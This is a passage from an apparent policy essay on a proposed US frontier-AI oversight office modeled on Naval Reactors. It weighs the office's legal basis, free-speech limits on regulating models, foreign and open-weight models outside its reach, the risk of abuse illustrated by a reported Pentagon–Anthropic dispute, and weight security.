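Advanced chips are scarce, however, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might indirectly prevent anyone else from training a frontier model by reserving enough chips for its own project. Read literally, the Act seems to allow this, but she acknowledges disagreement about whether it is feasible. Reserving chips would be a clumsy way to stop one dangerous training run, since it would stop the harmless ones too.

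LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a strong oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation. AEI's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI* finds no clear provision in the Defense Production Act for stopping AI development. An office that depended on the Act would also need Congress to keep renewing it. As of February 2026, the latest extension ran only through September.

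Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for an agency to rely on a creative reading of existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress would therefore have to give the office explicit authority over training, internal use and release.

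Ordinary rulemaking would then slow the office down. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can then take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The leading AI model would typically change about four times in that period.

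Naval Reactors can skip public comment because the law exempts rules about military functions and government contracts. Headquarters can change a valve's leak limit by letter. If the AI office changed its monitoring requirement for every developer, it would probably be making a rule that requires public comment. Mark and Scher point out that Congress could waive the comment period and the White House review. Courts also let agencies skip steps for good cause. After the September 11 attacks, they let the government skip public comment on a rule for revoking the licenses of pilots who posed a security risk, although officials didn't issue the rule until 2003.

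### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

A developer could argue that the office was censoring it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. Training algorithms probably count as speech because engineers read and discuss them. Text that a person produces with a model probably counts too. The weights probably don't, because they are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine.

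The answer would affect each of the office's powers differently. If a court did find that speech was involved, these are the tests it would probably apply:

| What the office does | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Requires security or testing, whatever the model says | The rule is substantially related to an important public interest |
| Bars outputs on a subject, such as making a pathogen | The rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest |
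| Requires approval before release | Clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a good reason for any refusal |
| Forbids researchers to publish a finding | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

The government could probably pass most of these tests. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without proof that an attack was near. Under the same reasoning, a rule against helping people make biological weapons should have a good chance. But a court might decide that the risk of AI escaping human control is too speculative.

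An office modeled on Naval Reactors would have the most trouble with its test for approving releases. At a shipyard, the people who want to proceed have to show that doing so is safe, but if releasing a model counted as speech, the government would have to show that the release was dangerous. The office would then also need clear standards, which would be hard to reconcile with a classified test. It could avoid these problems if courts agreed that model weights aren't speech, or that its rules had nothing to do with what a model says.

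Stopping publication of research would be harder still. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that claimed to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The hydrogen bomb's power was already known, but the office would be asking a court to accept a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated.

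### Access and trade secrets

Representatives also need a legal right to be in the building. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in, and a representative who reads incident logs every morning can't get a warrant each time. The Court allows exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

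Congress could solve most of this by making access for inspectors a condition of permission to train large models. Civilian nuclear plants accept inspectors on similar terms. No court has tested such a condition on an AI developer, and the developer might argue that it had no real choice but to agree.

The government might also have to compensate companies if it discloses their trade secrets. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation if it broke a promise to keep them confidential. But it owed nothing for data the company had submitted after the law made clear what officials could disclose. Congress should therefore decide what the office may publish before its representatives start collecting anything.

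The office has a weak legal basis today, but Congress could give it most of the legal authority it needs. The main remaining uncertainty would be free-speech challenges, which would be strongest against rules on research and AI outputs.

### Models beyond the office's reach

An American office could at best control American developers. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

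Some developers also publish their models' weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 152.7 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 and slightly below GPT-5.2. No government can recall it, because people around the world can keep their own copies.

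So if the office refused to approve a dangerous American model, people might be able to download one of similar ability a few months later. The index measures general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter.

American crews were safe even though Naval Reactors never controlled Soviet reactors, because a meltdown on a Soviet submarine mostly endangered its own crew and the people nearby. But a foreign AI model could help someone attack an American hospital's computers even if nobody at the hospital had used the model.

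A few months' delay could still be valuable if defenders used it well. Under Ball and Frazier's plan, the Commerce Department's center would test a model two or three weeks before release and pass any worrying results to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged a serious incident imminent, the agency could use an emergency fund to help local governments and companies find and fix weaknesses. Ball and Frazier made this system voluntary, but a compulsory hold could give defenders more time.

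The office would also oversee the companies that move first, so it could learn about a new danger before it spread. That is a good reason to have the office, but it wouldn't give the United States the control over AI that the Navy has over its own reactors. Only agreements with other governments could provide much of the missing control.

### Could the office itself be abused?

Naval Reactors has great power over about a hundred reactors, but a corrupt director couldn't use them to spy on citizens or influence an election. A director with similar power over the leading AI models might be able to do both.

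The government has already threatened to use its legal power to loosen a developer's restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those limits in its contract, but in January Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought the government might be able to force Anthropic to drop the contract terms but had a weaker case for making the company retrain the model.

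Rozenshtein also argued that Hegseth didn't have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. This dispute was public, but if a secret office controlled every large training run, its director could hint that a company's next approval depended on dropping a restriction, and outsiders might never hear about it.

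Some of Naval Reactors' strengths would make abuse of power harder to stop. The director's job protections would shield someone who abused the position, and classification could hide the evidence.

Congress could reduce the danger by letting the office refuse a release but not demand one or choose a model's political views. Courts could review its refusals, using judges and lawyers with security clearances where necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse's technical board would make it harder for one person to act alone. OpenAI wants several independent sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". That would also spread power, although OpenAI has an interest in a weaker gatekeeper.

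These limits would help against an ordinary abuse of power, but they would be weaker if the President, the director and the congressional majority all wanted the same thing. That weakness is the strongest argument against copying Naval Reactors' secrecy along with its authority, because an office that can stop every leading developer needs more outside scrutiny than one that oversees ship reactors.

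### Where the comparison holds better

The differences are smaller for models that the military buys under contract, for an AI project that the government runs itself, and for protecting model weights.

| Difference | Defense contract | Government-run project | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The government is one large buyer | The government is the main user | Most customers never need the weights |
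| Ownership | The developer usually keeps the model | The government controls the model | The developer keeps the weights |
| Specification | Easier for a narrow task | Still missing | Largely possible |
| Limits on rules and speech | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | Probably weak |
| Danger of abuse | Serious | Greatest | Smaller |

A defense contract gives the government some of the powers that Naval Reactors has over a supplier. The Pentagon can write the requirements, send inspectors and refuse the finished product. The requirements are also much simpler for a model that sorts maintenance records than for one that answers any question from anybody.

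But Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic shows that a military customer may want fewer restrictions than its supplier. The Navy itself would bear much of the harm from a reactor accident, whereas other people would bear most of the harm from mistakes if the Pentagon used AI for surveillance. An overseer of military AI would therefore need to be independent of the officials who wanted to use it.

A government-run project would come closest to Naval Reactors, because the government would direct the work itself. Hastings-Woodhouse adds safeguards that Naval Reactors lacks, including a team that only estimates the risk of catastrophe, separate from the people who manage it. She also wants plans in case model weights are stolen or insiders try to seize power.

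Such a project might still be reckless. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Its managers would face a deadline set by fear of China instead of by customers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present system does. He argues that its leaders should remain willing to give up the race. The managers would also have no better specification for a safe model than private developers do.

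Securing model weights is the best match for Naval Reactors' combination of secrecy, expertise and authority. The office could specify who may handle the weights, which computers may hold them and how much data can leave a building. It could hire skilled attackers to try to steal them, and intelligence agencies could warn it about foreign spies. Developers would have less reason to resist because they also want to protect their weights. A court would also be less likely to treat a security rule as censorship.

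OpenAI already supports a legal duty for developers to secure their unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff. The office could start with that duty and place cleared representatives where developers store the weights. This would not address models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, and a model with secure weights can still endanger its users.
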